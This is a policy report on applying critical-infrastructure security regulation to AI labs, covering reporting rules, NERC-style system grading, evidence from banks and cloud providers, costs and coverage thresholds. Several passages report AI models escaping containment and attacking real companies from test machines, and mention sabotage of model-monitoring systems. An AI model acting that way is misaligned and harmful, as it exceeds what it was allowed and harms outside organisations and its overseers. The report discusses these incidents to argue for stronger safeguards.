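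Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports CISA's estimate that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. The rule would generally apply to any company in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too big to count as a small business. It might therefore cover large labs as information technology companies, even without an AI sector, but this won't be certain until CISA publishes the final rule. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out that the proposed definitions rely on old descriptions of the sectors, many from 2015, which were not meant for regulation.

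The rule would improve on California's law because it counts a substantial loss of confidentiality as an incident. A covered lab would probably have to report stolen weights within 72 hours, even if the thief had not yet used them. The rule would be less useful for escaping agents, because it requires companies to report attacks on their own systems but not attacks by their models on other people's systems.

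### How NERC CIP grades a utility's systems

The electricity sector has some of the most detailed minimum rules. In August 2003 a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, and in 2005 Congress responded by making reliability standards mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes the standards, and a federal regulator approves them. NERC calls its security standards Critical Infrastructure Protection, or CIP.

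A utility identifies the computer systems that could affect the grid within 15 minutes if they failed or somebody misused them. It then grades each system by how much damage it could do. Fixed thresholds determine most of the grades, and the utility is not allowed to lower a system's grade because it has a backup.

| Grade | Example | Some of what the utility must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | The control centre of a large grid operator | Meet the medium requirements, put two different physical controls on entry, and check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days |
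| Medium | Systems that could knock out 1,500 megawatts at one power station | Control the boundary of the network, check for new security patches every 35 days, vet staff, and cut off leavers' access within 24 hours |
| Low | Systems at most smaller power stations and substations | Train staff in security, control physical access, limit outside connections and plan for incidents |

Some of the medium requirements, including vetting, apply only to systems with certain outside connections. Auditors check that utilities comply.

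NERC adopted fixed thresholds after trying self-assessment. Its early rules let each utility choose how to decide which of its assets were critical. In a 2009 survey, fewer than a third of the companies that responded said they had at least one critical asset.

### Pipelines, nuclear plants and the EU's NIS2

Two months after the Colonial attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered operators of the most important pipelines to adopt specific measures. The operators complained that some of these suited office computers better than pipeline controls. In 2022 the TSA rewrote the order to require outcomes instead. For example, a pipeline must be able to keep running safely when hackers have broken into the company's office network. Each operator proposes how to achieve the outcomes and must follow its plan once the TSA approves it. A lab could also propose its own measures,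 but an agency would first have to agree that they were good enough, which California's law does not require.

Nuclear plant regulation comes closest to RAND's scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies the attackers a plant must resist, including armed groups, insiders and hackers, and keeps the details secret. It also stages mock assaults at least every three years. A similar rule could require a lab to withstand, say, a criminal syndicate helped by one employee, but let the lab choose its defences.

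However, nuclear plants don't have to defend against attacks by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government, although it is less clear how this exemption applies to hacking. The same exemption for AI labs would mean they didn't have to defend against the most dangerous thieves. But no lab can be expected to stop the strongest intelligence services alone, so if a rule required labs to defend against them, the government would also have to help.

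The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, automatically imposes duties on most medium-sized and large companies in 18 critical sectors. They must manage security risks, check their suppliers and plan for disruption. They must also send an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. Authorities can inspect "essential" companies at any time and fine them up to a maximum that must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They generally investigate "important" companies only when they have evidence of a problem.

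NIS2 lists cloud providers and data centre operators but not AI labs, though a lab that also rents out computing power might be covered. It sorts companies mainly by sector and size. This works well enough for finding companies that many customers rely on, because bigger companies usually have more customers, but it could miss a small lab with a very dangerous model.

Congress could also regulate labs directly, without a critical infrastructure designation. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a bill from July 2026, would make developers of the riskiest models give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to them at least 21 days before release. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a lab that refused could be fined at least $100,000 a day. But the lab would not have to fix any problems the NSA found, so the bill sets no minimum level of security.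 The bill would also require labs to make the weights available, which might create another copy for spies to target.

A companion bill might help attackers by publishing details of large data centres' backup power and stored fuel. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, so those details would be useful to an enemy planning to cut off their electricity.

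### Whether the category is too broad

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, thinks critical infrastructure is too broad a category to build regulation on. Its early 2024 paper *Critical Risks* noted that CISA's profile of the chemical sector includes perfume and vehicle paint, and that the commercial facilities sector includes casinos. By CISA's figures, three of the 16 sectors make up more than half of the US economy, though the figures may overlap.

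A broad definition of critical infrastructure suited the original purpose of sharing warnings widely, but it is much less suitable when duties come with it. According to Mercatus, a Senate bill meant to regulate AI only in the management and operation of critical infrastructure could have covered driverless taxis and hospital equipment. CISA's proposed reporting rule would cover 316,000 organisations, which suggests that the worry about breadth was justified.

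This is a good argument against putting duties on a whole AI sector, from chip factories to delivery platforms, but a weak one against rules for a few labs or for particular systems inside them. The Mercatus Center itself prefers a shorter list of "systemically important critical infrastructure", an idea from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created. Companies on this list would have to meet minimum security standards. In return, according to PubKGroup's *Carrots and Sticks Proposed for "Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure"*, they might get protection from lawsuits and priority for federal aid after an attack. Congress has not enacted this proposal.

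The bargain could suit labs because there are so few of them. But protecting labs from lawsuits could leave outsiders bearing more of the loss, as it could have under California's SB 813. Help against foreign intelligence services would be a better reward, because labs need it and cannot buy it.

CISA is moving in a similar direction. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, has said that the agency is shifting its focus from broad sectors to the "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most damage (GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*).

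### The proposal for an AI sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation published its proposal on 20 August 2026. Under the proposal, the president would designate the sector in a memorandum and give it a lead agency, which would coordinate with the labs and identify the systemically important ones. Jessica Maksimov, a co-author, told CyberScoop that CISA made the most sense as the lead agency because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that span several of them.

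Minimum rules would come separately. Congress would direct CISA to set up a task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres, and to develop enforceable standards with AI companies. Starting with data centres is reasonable because they hold the model weights. But several of the 2026 breaches came from badly configured tests at a contractor, which an audit of the lab's data centres could easily miss.

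Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects the government to eventually treat at least the most capable models as critical infrastructure, in a new sector or an existing one. But he predicts that agencies will fight over which one leads. The Commerce and Treasury departments have had more prominent roles in AI policy under President Trump, and Hayden recalled that the attempt to create a space sector had also struggled to find a lead agency. Andersen seems less concerned about formal titles. He said in March that relationships should guide which agency leads, according to CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*.

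CISA's limited capacity is another worry. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that after heavy staff cuts the agency had still not replaced its chief AI officer. CISA also did not get initial access to Anthropic's Mythos, although other agencies did. It would struggle to decide how well labs should protect the most capable models if it could not examine them.

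Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center and co-wrote *Load-Bearing*, also expects the government to designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic eventually. He warned against simply telling AI companies to work like the existing sectors, which he described as "all over the place". Designation might help a lab a great deal if its sector were as well organised as finance, but might bring little more than meetings if the sector were weak.

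A new programme called ANCHOR-CI might bring labs into those meetings without creating a new sector. The Department of Homeland Security launched it in July 2026 to replace a partnership council that the Trump administration had ended in March 2025. Its councils, where officials and companies discuss threats, are advisory and have an initial term of two years (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Hayden said that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA call meetings quickly when a new threat appears. The agency's director can also add individual companies to existing sectors, so CISA could bring in a lab without waiting for the president.

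A lab may not tell the others much at these meetings. Key meetings are exempt from public transparency laws, according to CyberScoop, and that should encourage openness. But Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that the new programme leaves out the liability protections its predecessor offered. A lab's lawyers might therefore tell its staff not to discuss a breach in front of competitors and officials. Kolasky thinks it is still unclear whether ANCHOR-CI will work better than the old system.

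### Grading a lab's systems

Fixed grades like NERC's could be useful whether or not anyone designates an AI sector, because one lab's models can differ widely in how dangerous they are. A lab might have an unreleased model that can break into well-defended companies by itself, while the model it sells is much less dangerous and the one it sold two years ago is no better than today's free models.

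NERC's method would grade each of the lab's systems by how badly it could disrupt service to customers within 15 minutes. A second set of grades could reflect the worst harm to outsiders if someone stole or altered what the system holds, or if a model escaped from it.

| System | Grade for disruption within 15 minutes | Grade for theft, tampering or escape |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that answer customers | High | Medium |
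| Customers' stored documents | Low | Medium |
| Training machines that hold the unreleased model | Low | High |
| A contractor's test machines running that model | Low | High |
| Archive of the two-year-old model | Low | Low |
| Researchers' laptops on the training network | Low | High |

A sensible rule would give each system the higher of its two grades. If only the disruption grade counted, the training and test machines would need little more than the basics, even though models attacked real companies from such test machines in 2026.

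High-grade systems that hold weights might need a hardware limit on how fast data can leave and a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights. High-grade test machines would need to be checked for unapproved internet connections before every test. Medium-grade systems might need vetted staff and a controlled network boundary. Even the archive would need basic protection, because NERC requires some protection for every graded system.

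The 15-minute limit works for outages but not for theft, because a thief may wait months before using a model. Thresholds are also harder to set for models than for power stations, whose output can be measured in megawatts and hardly changes from year to year. A regulator could grade a model as high if it breaks into, say, one in 20 simulated company networks, but the same model might do much better next month with improved software around it. Utilities must review their grades at least every 15 months, while a lab would need to grade every new model and regrade an old one whenever tests showed a large improvement.

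NERC's rule against counting backups also needs changing. It makes sense for the servers, because a regulator can't assume that every customer has another supplier ready, but not for the old model, which gets a low grade because free models can do the same things. When NERC let utilities identify their own critical assets, few identified any, so the lab should not decide by itself when a free model is good enough to justify a lower grade.

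The laptops get a high grade only because of the network they are on. NERC similarly requires strong protection for ordinary computers that share a protected network with an important system. Some power companies have split up a station's controls so that no single system could knock out 1,500 megawatts. Splitting the controls lowers the grade and limits the damage an intruder could do. If the lab moved the laptops to a separate network, it would have fewer machines to protect at the highest grade, and a thief would have fewer ways to reach the weights.

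## Whether security rules have made banks, cloud providers and utilities more secure

Banks, cloud providers and utilities have had to meet external security requirements for years. If those requirements have done little to improve their security, AI labs would gain little from similar ones.

A security rule could reduce the number of breaches, limit the loss from each one, or help firms recover faster. It could also lead firms to test their defences better, though this helps only if they fix what the tests find. A rule may succeed in one of these ways and fail in another. For example, a law that makes companies tell customers about stolen passwords can limit the loss even if it doesn't prevent the theft, because customers can change their passwords before a thief uses them.

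### Why the effect is hard to measure

Rules that require companies to report breaches push up the number reported, which makes that number a poor measure of security. Suppose companies in one state suffer 100 breaches a year and disclose 20. The state then makes disclosure compulsory, and companies become more careful. They now suffer 80 breaches and disclose 60. The law has cut breaches by a fifth, but the number disclosed has tripled. For this reason, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, counted crimes against consumers instead of breaches.

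Comparing banks with unregulated companies doesn't show much about whether security rules work, because criminals have more reason to attack banks. The power companies' rules are also hard to judge by results. Nobody has publicly confirmed a cyberattack that caused a large blackout in North America. The rules may have helped prevent one, but the foreign agencies capable of causing a blackout may have had no reason to do so.

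It is hard to tell whether certificates make firms more secure, because careful firms are more likely to get them. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies basic protections such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The government cites a figure that organisations with the certificate make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The protections probably stop many common attacks, but certified organisations are probably more careful in other ways too. A fairer test would look at suppliers that got the certificate only because a government contract required it.

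Evidence about the payment-card standard, which card companies impose on businesses that handle card data, has a similar flaw. Verizon, which investigates card breaches, reported for years that none of the breached companies had been fully compliant when they were breached. This doesn't strongly support the standard, because most companies that had not been breached would also have fallen short of full compliance. By Verizon's own count, only about 28% of the organisations it assessed in 2019 had stayed fully compliant between assessments. An investigator who already knows about a breach will also look harder for faults.

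### Laws that make companies disclose breaches

Breach-notification laws are easier to study because American states adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet. California's took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had one. The laws apply to companies of all kinds, not just banks or cloud providers.

Romanosky and colleagues estimated how state data breach disclosure laws affected identity theft, using thefts reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, between 2002 and 2009. They had 800 observations, one for each state in each half-year, and allowed for differences in income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. In the published version, they estimate that a law reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Their estimate in an earlier version was 5.7%, with a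 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%.

The earlier version also gives reasons for caution. The effect was clear about a year after a law came into force but not after six or eighteen months, and stricter laws did no better than weaker ones. Its size is also rather surprising. The researchers describe it as a reduction in identity theft caused by breaches, but their data cover all reported identity theft, including thefts that began with a lost wallet. They cite a study of Secret Service cases in which companies were the source of about a quarter of thefts with a known origin. If that share is typical, a 5.7% fall in all identity theft would mean that the laws prevented more than a fifth of the thefts that began with companies. That is a lot to expect from warning letters, which 44% of identity theft victims in another study had ignored.

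Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, studied the laws of all 50 states and the District of Columbia and found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the data. They consider their estimates precise enough to rule out a meaningful effect. Compulsory reporting could hide a real fall in the number of breaches, because more breaches are reported, but it is less able to explain the result for misuse.

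One reason for the disagreement may be that the laws differ. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used about 20 years of FTC data to estimate the effect of particular provisions. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states without it, choosing the weights so that identity theft had followed a similar path in both before adoption. If identity theft was then lower in the adopting state than in the average, he attributed the difference to the provision.

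| What the law adds | Average change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Companies must disclose a theft of encrypted data if the thief could also unlock it | −11.5% |
| Companies must tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Companies must meet a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Companies must tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| The state's first notification law | −5.6% |
| Victims can sue | −3.4% |
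| Companies must disclose even breaches they judge to be low-risk | +4.9% |

These figures are less exact than they look. The twenty years of data include few years from before some of the laws, and victims do not report every theft. The effects also varied from state to state. A state may strengthen its law in several ways at once, so the reductions probably overlap and should not be added together. Kesari cannot tell why notifying a regulator helps, though he notes that a regulator has more expertise and resources than the average consumer. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) had already suggested that companies might need oversight to make them comply.

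For AI labs, the result for regulators is more useful than the one for consumers. Someone who learns that a thief has her bank details can freeze her credit record, but someone who might later be attacked with a stolen model could do very little with a notice of the theft, even if the lab knew whom to notify. A regulator that learned of the theft could warn the companies most likely to be attacked and check whether other labs had the same weakness.

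### What testers still find in supervised firms

British financial regulators publish a yearly summary of what hired hackers found in CBEST tests. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests. The hackers got in or moved around by exploiting weak passwords, passwords that staff had saved in spreadsheets or shared folders, and computers that lacked security updates. Some firms had not separated the networks where they develop software from their live systems. Some helpdesks barely checked who was calling. The regulators counted 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test.

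Most of these weaknesses are basic, and supervisors have been running the tests for over a decade. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that missing updates left systems open to publicly known flaws. The Bank thinks firms often fix the fault that was found but leave its cause in place. For example, a bank might update the old server that the testers used but still lack a complete list of its servers, so the next team finds another outdated one.

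So years of supervision have not got rid of elementary mistakes, even at important financial firms. But the findings do not show that supervision has failed, because the tested firms change from year to year, the Bank does not report how many firms had each weakness, and nobody runs the same tests on similar unsupervised firms. A skilled team with months to try will also usually find a weakness.

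The tests are stronger evidence against relying on firms' self-assessments. In 2025, firms scored their own threat intelligence, the work of finding out who might attack them and how, above target in every area, and rated day-to-day operations highest. Regulation Tomorrow's *2024 CBEST thematic findings* (2024) reported that the previous year's assessments had shown weaknesses in those same operations. Firms may have improved, the 2025 group may have been better to begin with, or they may have overrated themselves.

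### Microsoft's stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

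When someone logs in to cloud email, the provider issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and they used it to sign their own tokens. These tokens should not have worked on business and government accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software allowed them to. The hackers could therefore open almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

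Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. But it was still replacing its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether after this work was linked to a major outage in 2021. In effect, it accepted a bigger risk to confidentiality to avoid a risk to availability. Microsoft also had no alarm to alert staff when a key was too old.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, because its security staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department had not bought that licence, so it could not fully investigate what the hackers had done before Microsoft warned it.

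Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key, but nine months later it still did not know. In September 2023 it had published a probable explanation, but it soon realised that this was wrong in important respects. It did not correct the explanation until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

Microsoft lacked some important defences even though its cloud services had FedRAMP approvals and ISO 27001 certificates at the time. The rules were partly to blame, because the NIST catalogue behind FedRAMP requires organisations to manage their keys but leaves much of the detail to them. The Board found that the government's compliance requirements did not consistently demand sound practice. It recommended adding protections for cloud login systems to the catalogue and holding special FedRAMP reviews of approved services after serious incidents.

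But Microsoft had also failed to carry out its own plan to retire the key. A requirement to manage keys achieves little if nobody checks whether the company follows its plan. An examiner who asked for a list of active keys and their dates could have found the problem in 2021.

At least one major cloud provider already used each of the main technical defences that the Board recommended. Google, for instance, kept a record of many of the login tokens it issued so that it could reject forged ones. It had rebuilt its login systems after hackers broke into the company in 2009. This suggests that a breach can improve a company's security more than certification does, though AI labs should not need to have their model weights stolen before they improve theirs.

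A theft of model weights could be even harder to detect. The State Department detected the hackers because they had to return to Microsoft's systems each time they used the key. Someone who has stolen weights doesn't have to return to the lab's systems, so a record of the copying may be the lab's only evidence. The Board wants cloud providers to log all access to their signing keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires. A similar rule for access to model weights would make sense.

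### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose software watches computers for signs of attack, sent a routine update to its customers' Windows machines. The update supplied 21 items of data where the software expected 20. Because the software runs at the deepest level of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again whenever they restarted.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost a total of $5.4 billion.

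CrowdStrike had checked the update with an automatic tool, but the tool was also faulty. The company then sent the update to everyone at once. If it had started with 1% of the machines that eventually failed, about 85,000 would have crashed, and CrowdStrike could have stopped the release. Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's main software, but not this kind of update. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control.

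CrowdStrike's customers needed a rule requiring such updates to be released gradually, and there was none. CrowdStrike had security certificates and a FedRAMP approval, but these were largely irrelevant because nobody had broken in. An auditor who checked whether somebody had approved the update might have been satisfied. Security rules may even have made the outage worse. Many of them, including the payment-card standard, require protection against malicious software, which gave companies a reason to install products like CrowdStrike's, but the rules did not prevent one bad update from disabling every machine.

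Rules for CrowdStrike's customers were more relevant. British financial firms already had to identify their important services and prepare for disruption. The FCA later said that firms which had mapped their suppliers and rehearsed their response coped better with the outage. This gives some support to rules on operational resilience, though it comes from the regulator that enforces them and is not a controlled comparison. Britain's regime for critical third parties was not yet in force when the outage happened, and CrowdStrike is not among the nine companies the Treasury has designated since.

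A lab that replaces a model for all its customers at once takes a similar risk, which it can reduce by giving the new version to a few customers first.

### Whether compliance displaces security

Many security professionals complain that compliance takes the place of security. They say staff spend their time collecting screenshots for auditors, and managers stop paying for improvements once the company has passed an audit. The American retailer Target passed its payment-card assessment in September 2013. Hackers stole 40 million card numbers from it before Christmas that year, and staff failed to act on warnings from the company's monitoring software.

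This complaint has some statistical support. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson studied American healthcare organisations, which have to follow federal rules on patients' data. They reported in 2014 that security investments made before any breach were associated with fewer failures, even when outside pressure prompted them, though the benefit was then smaller. However, organisations that invest voluntarily may have better managers, who would get more out of any investment.

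Supporters of minimum rules reply that the rules are mainly for the firms that would otherwise do least. The British tests support their case because they found missing updates and passwords in spreadsheets, which minimum rules are good at preventing. The record of American utilities also supports it, since few of them identified any critical assets when they could decide for themselves.

Both sides may be right about different firms. Suppose a careless lab has a 20% chance each year of a serious breach, which would cost outsiders $1 billion. A careful lab has only a 2% chance, but a breach there would cost outsiders $10 billion because its models are more dangerous. The expected loss from each lab is $200 million a year. Now suppose a minimum security rule cuts the careless lab's risk to 8% but raises the careful lab's to 3% by distracting its staff with paperwork. The total expected loss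 falls from $400 million to $380 million a year. If the careful lab's risk rose to 4% instead, the total would rise to $480 million.

These figures are invented, and a well-written rule might not distract the careful lab. But if the labs with the most dangerous models are also the best defended, improving security at the weakest labs is not enough, and regulators should be especially careful not to waste the strongest labs' time. Regulators could accept the results of a realistic test attack in place of some paperwork, and require detailed checklists only for basic measures that a firm can verify automatically.

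### Which features have the best support

Mandatory disclosure has the most statistical evidence, but the results conflict. The strongest case is for requiring companies to report breaches promptly to a regulator, with no loophole for keeping a serious theft secret. Requiring them to announce every minor breach publicly has much weaker support and may do harm.

The evidence for testing firms by attacking their systems is more direct. CBEST shows that hired hackers find serious weaknesses in firms that already have security teams, auditors and supervisors, but not how many real breaches the tests prevent. To find that out, regulators could test some randomly chosen firms a year earlier than others and compare how many of the same weaknesses remained.

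The case for letting a supervisor order repairs rests on examples, because none of these studies compares firms under such a supervisor with similar firms without one. The examples are still fairly persuasive. The British tests keep finding the same kinds of fault, and Microsoft left an old key active for two years after the key should have been retired. The Review Board could only make recommendations, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. But Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had far more power than the Board and still did not make the bank fix its problems in time.

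## What such rules cost and how fast they can move

Security rules that work may still cost more than they are worth, or take effect after the danger has changed. Comparable schemes give some support to both objections.

### What comparable schemes cost

Two American schemes have fairly detailed cost figures. For one, FedRAMP, Federal Times (2016) reported that four cloud providers spent an average of $2.25 million each to get approved, then $1 million a year on monitoring. Engineering took $1.1 million of the approval cost, and the other half or so went on documents, assessors and reviews to prove that the service was secure.

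The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later asked 13 providers what they had spent on approvals between 2020 and 2022. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports estimates from eight of them, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. Four of the eight left out their own labour and contractors, so the true costs were probably higher.

The other scheme is the Pentagon's certification of its contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The Pentagon estimates that a Level 2 certificate costs a larger company about $118,000 over three years (Federal Register, 2024). That covers only the check, because the Pentagon assumed that contractors had already installed the security measures, which their contracts required them to do by the end of 2017. Many had not, so their actual costs were higher.

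Level 3 adds stricter measures for a small group of contractors. The Pentagon expects a larger company to spend $21.1 million installing them and $4.12 million a year after that, or about $33.5 million over three years. The checks for both levels add only about $160,000, so a company that still has a lot of security to build would spend far more on the security than on the checks.

### Whether a lab could afford more

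Suppose a law made each lab spend $500 million a year on security, about 20 times what the Pentagon expects a larger company to spend in its first year at Level 3. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The required spending would be less than 1% of that, but five times the annual revenue of a firm that takes in $100 million.

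The big labs are less rich than their revenue suggests, because they also have enormous costs. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), most labs have debts that few other industries would tolerate relative to their income. Still, a company that can raise money to build data centres can probably raise money to guard them too.

A lab may be able to afford a security programme that is not worth its price. In the earlier example, a serious breach cost society $10 billion, so cutting its yearly probability by one percentage point was worth $100 million. A $500 million programme would have to cut the probability by five points to break even. If the breach would cost $100 billion, half a point would be enough. The case for expensive security therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the lab's models are.

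### Costs outside the security budget

The larger drawback of strong security may be slower research. Suppose a researcher's experiments take two days each. In 240 working days she can run 120 of them, one after another. If she has to wait a day for approval before each one, she can run only 80. She would lose much less if she could work on a second experiment while waiting, but some experiments depend on the result of the previous one.

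Restrictions on software would also slow researchers down. They rely on many free software packages, some maintained by a single volunteer, and an attacker who corrupts one can get into the lab's systems. At SL5, RAND recommends using only software that the lab has written itself or got from an extremely reliable source. But replacing all those packages would take years, and the replacements might be less safe at first because fewer people would be using them and noticing flaws. The lab would also have to hire more engineers, any of whom could insert a flaw on purpose. AI may reduce this problem by making such flaws easier to find.

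Dividing staff into compartments protects secrets because a spy in one team learns little about the others. But researchers then can't discuss their work as widely and may repeat each other's mistakes. Vetting delays hiring and may exclude good people who have done nothing wrong.

Safety research could suffer more than other work. Much of it consists of testing the newest model in many ways, so many people need access to the model the lab most wants to lock away. Researchers studying a model's inner workings may also need to export large amounts of data, which could reveal part of the weights. A lab can reduce the damage by letting researchers use a smaller or older model when that is good enough, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the newest one.

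Some of what SL5 needs does not exist yet. Banks keep their most important encryption keys in tamper-resistant devices that use the keys without releasing them, and RAND called in 2024 for research on a similar device for AI models. Even with the equipment, a lab would have to change how its staff work, and researchers would ask for exceptions if the changes came suddenly. A rule that demanded SL5 within a year would therefore probably fail.

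### How slowly rules arrive

Britain's regime for critical third parties took about three years to reach its first companies. Parliament passed the law in 2023, the rules came into force on 1 January 2025, and the first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, according to National Law Review. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead among AI models changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks.

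This comparison makes the rules look more outdated than they would be. The same few companies keep overtaking one another, so a rule that covers all of them still covers the leader after each change. A lab also doesn't need new kinds of security measures whenever a rival releases a better model. The British regime sped up once it was in place, and five more designations came four months after the first.

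CMMC is a stronger example for critics. The Pentagon published its contract rule for the scheme in September 2025, five years after introducing it, according to JD Supra's *Ready or Not, CMMC Is Here*. The scheme will not be fully in force until November 2028, nearly 11 years after contractors were supposed to have the measures in place. The 2024 rule also ties the scheme to the second revision of NIST's standard, although NIST had published the third five months earlier.

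### How rules could keep up

A legislature can write a rule that states an outcome and leaves the method to the company, such as requiring that no employee acting alone can copy a model's weights. That rule would still make sense after the lab had replaced all its equipment, but rules of this kind make it less clear what counts as compliance. FedRAMP's 20x route takes this approach, and assessors in its second pilot were unsure how deeply and widely to test (FedRAMP, 2026). Detailed rules don't entirely solve this problem, since some providers told GAO that assessors had interpreted the older, more detailed requirements inconsistently.

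Another approach is to impose stricter duties once a model reaches a certain level of capability, as the labs' own policies do. The rule then needs no amendment when a more dangerous model appears, but the lab has less time to prepare. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that such triggers would also discourage developers from investigating or disclosing dangerous properties. They add that a model's abilities are hardest to judge during training, when some of the dangers may first appear.

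Legislators could also set the general duty and let an expert body update the details, which is how power companies get their security standards. This approach gives up some democratic control, and a lab that has just built what the standard requires may have to rebuild it when the standard changes. The experts may also come mostly from the labs. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, thinks regulators will need technical input from the labs but should not let them write their own rules.

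Finally, the authority can do its own work faster. When the US government called for reform in 2024, a FedRAMP approval took more than a year on average. A year later, the General Services Administration, which runs the programme, announced that it had cut this to about five weeks (GSA, 2025). Providers and agencies had told GAO about slow replies, staff turnover and incomplete paperwork, so some of the old delay had little to do with careful checking. One provider waited several months for an update on its application.

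The 20x framework took 19 months of work before Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first full certificate in autumn 2026, at roughly the old Moderate level. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reports that 26 companies received pilot certificates in the meantime, under rules that required less assurance than the final ones. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* lists OpenAI's ChatGPT among the pilot products. It also reports that nobody yet has a 20x certificate at the old High level, which RAND includes in SL4 and which matters most for model weights.

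A quick approval can also give buyers unwarranted confidence in a lab's security. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to government users through an approved version of ChatGPT only weeks after one of the models took part in an autonomous attack. The approval covered the service but provided little information about how OpenAI contained its models during tests.

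But slow approvals aren't necessarily thorough. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, found that FedRAMP approved a major Microsoft cloud product even though Microsoft had failed for years to explain fully how it protected sensitive data, and government reviewers could not vouch for the product's security. A five-week review that can end in refusal would be more useful than a years-long review that ends in approval despite such gaps.

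### Which companies to cover

Under the principle of proportionality, a company's security duties should grow with the harm it could cause, and their burden should not exceed their benefit. A $500 million security programme would be absurd for a firm with a harmless model, so the law needs a way to decide which companies to cover.

Many AI laws and bills measure a model by the number of calculations used to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is a poor guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many leading models at coding. Training it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. A trained model can also do better if it has more computing power to work through each question, which the count doesn't include. It is also unclear which training calculations to count. If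 a training run fails halfway and the lab restarts it from an earlier point, a regulator must decide whether to include the lost work.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies instead. They suggest, for example, covering any that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare this with banking and insurance, where products change quickly and a company's mistakes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory.

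Their argument is particularly strong for security. A rule about individual models could miss the theft of a training method that isn't specific to any one model, or an insider's sabotage of the systems that monitor all the models.

No single threshold covers every company that might be dangerous, as four imaginary labs show.

| | More than 10²⁶ calculations | Revenue above $500 million | AI research spending above $1 billion a year |
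|---|---|---|---|
| A leading lab with many customers | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A lab that spends $3 billion a year and sells nothing | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| A start-up that trains one very large model for $200 million | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| A small lab that trains a dangerous model efficiently for $50 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Revenue is a poor guide to hazard because a revenue threshold exempts labs that sell nothing, as the FRONTIER Act's audit rules would. A threshold based on spending alone would be better.

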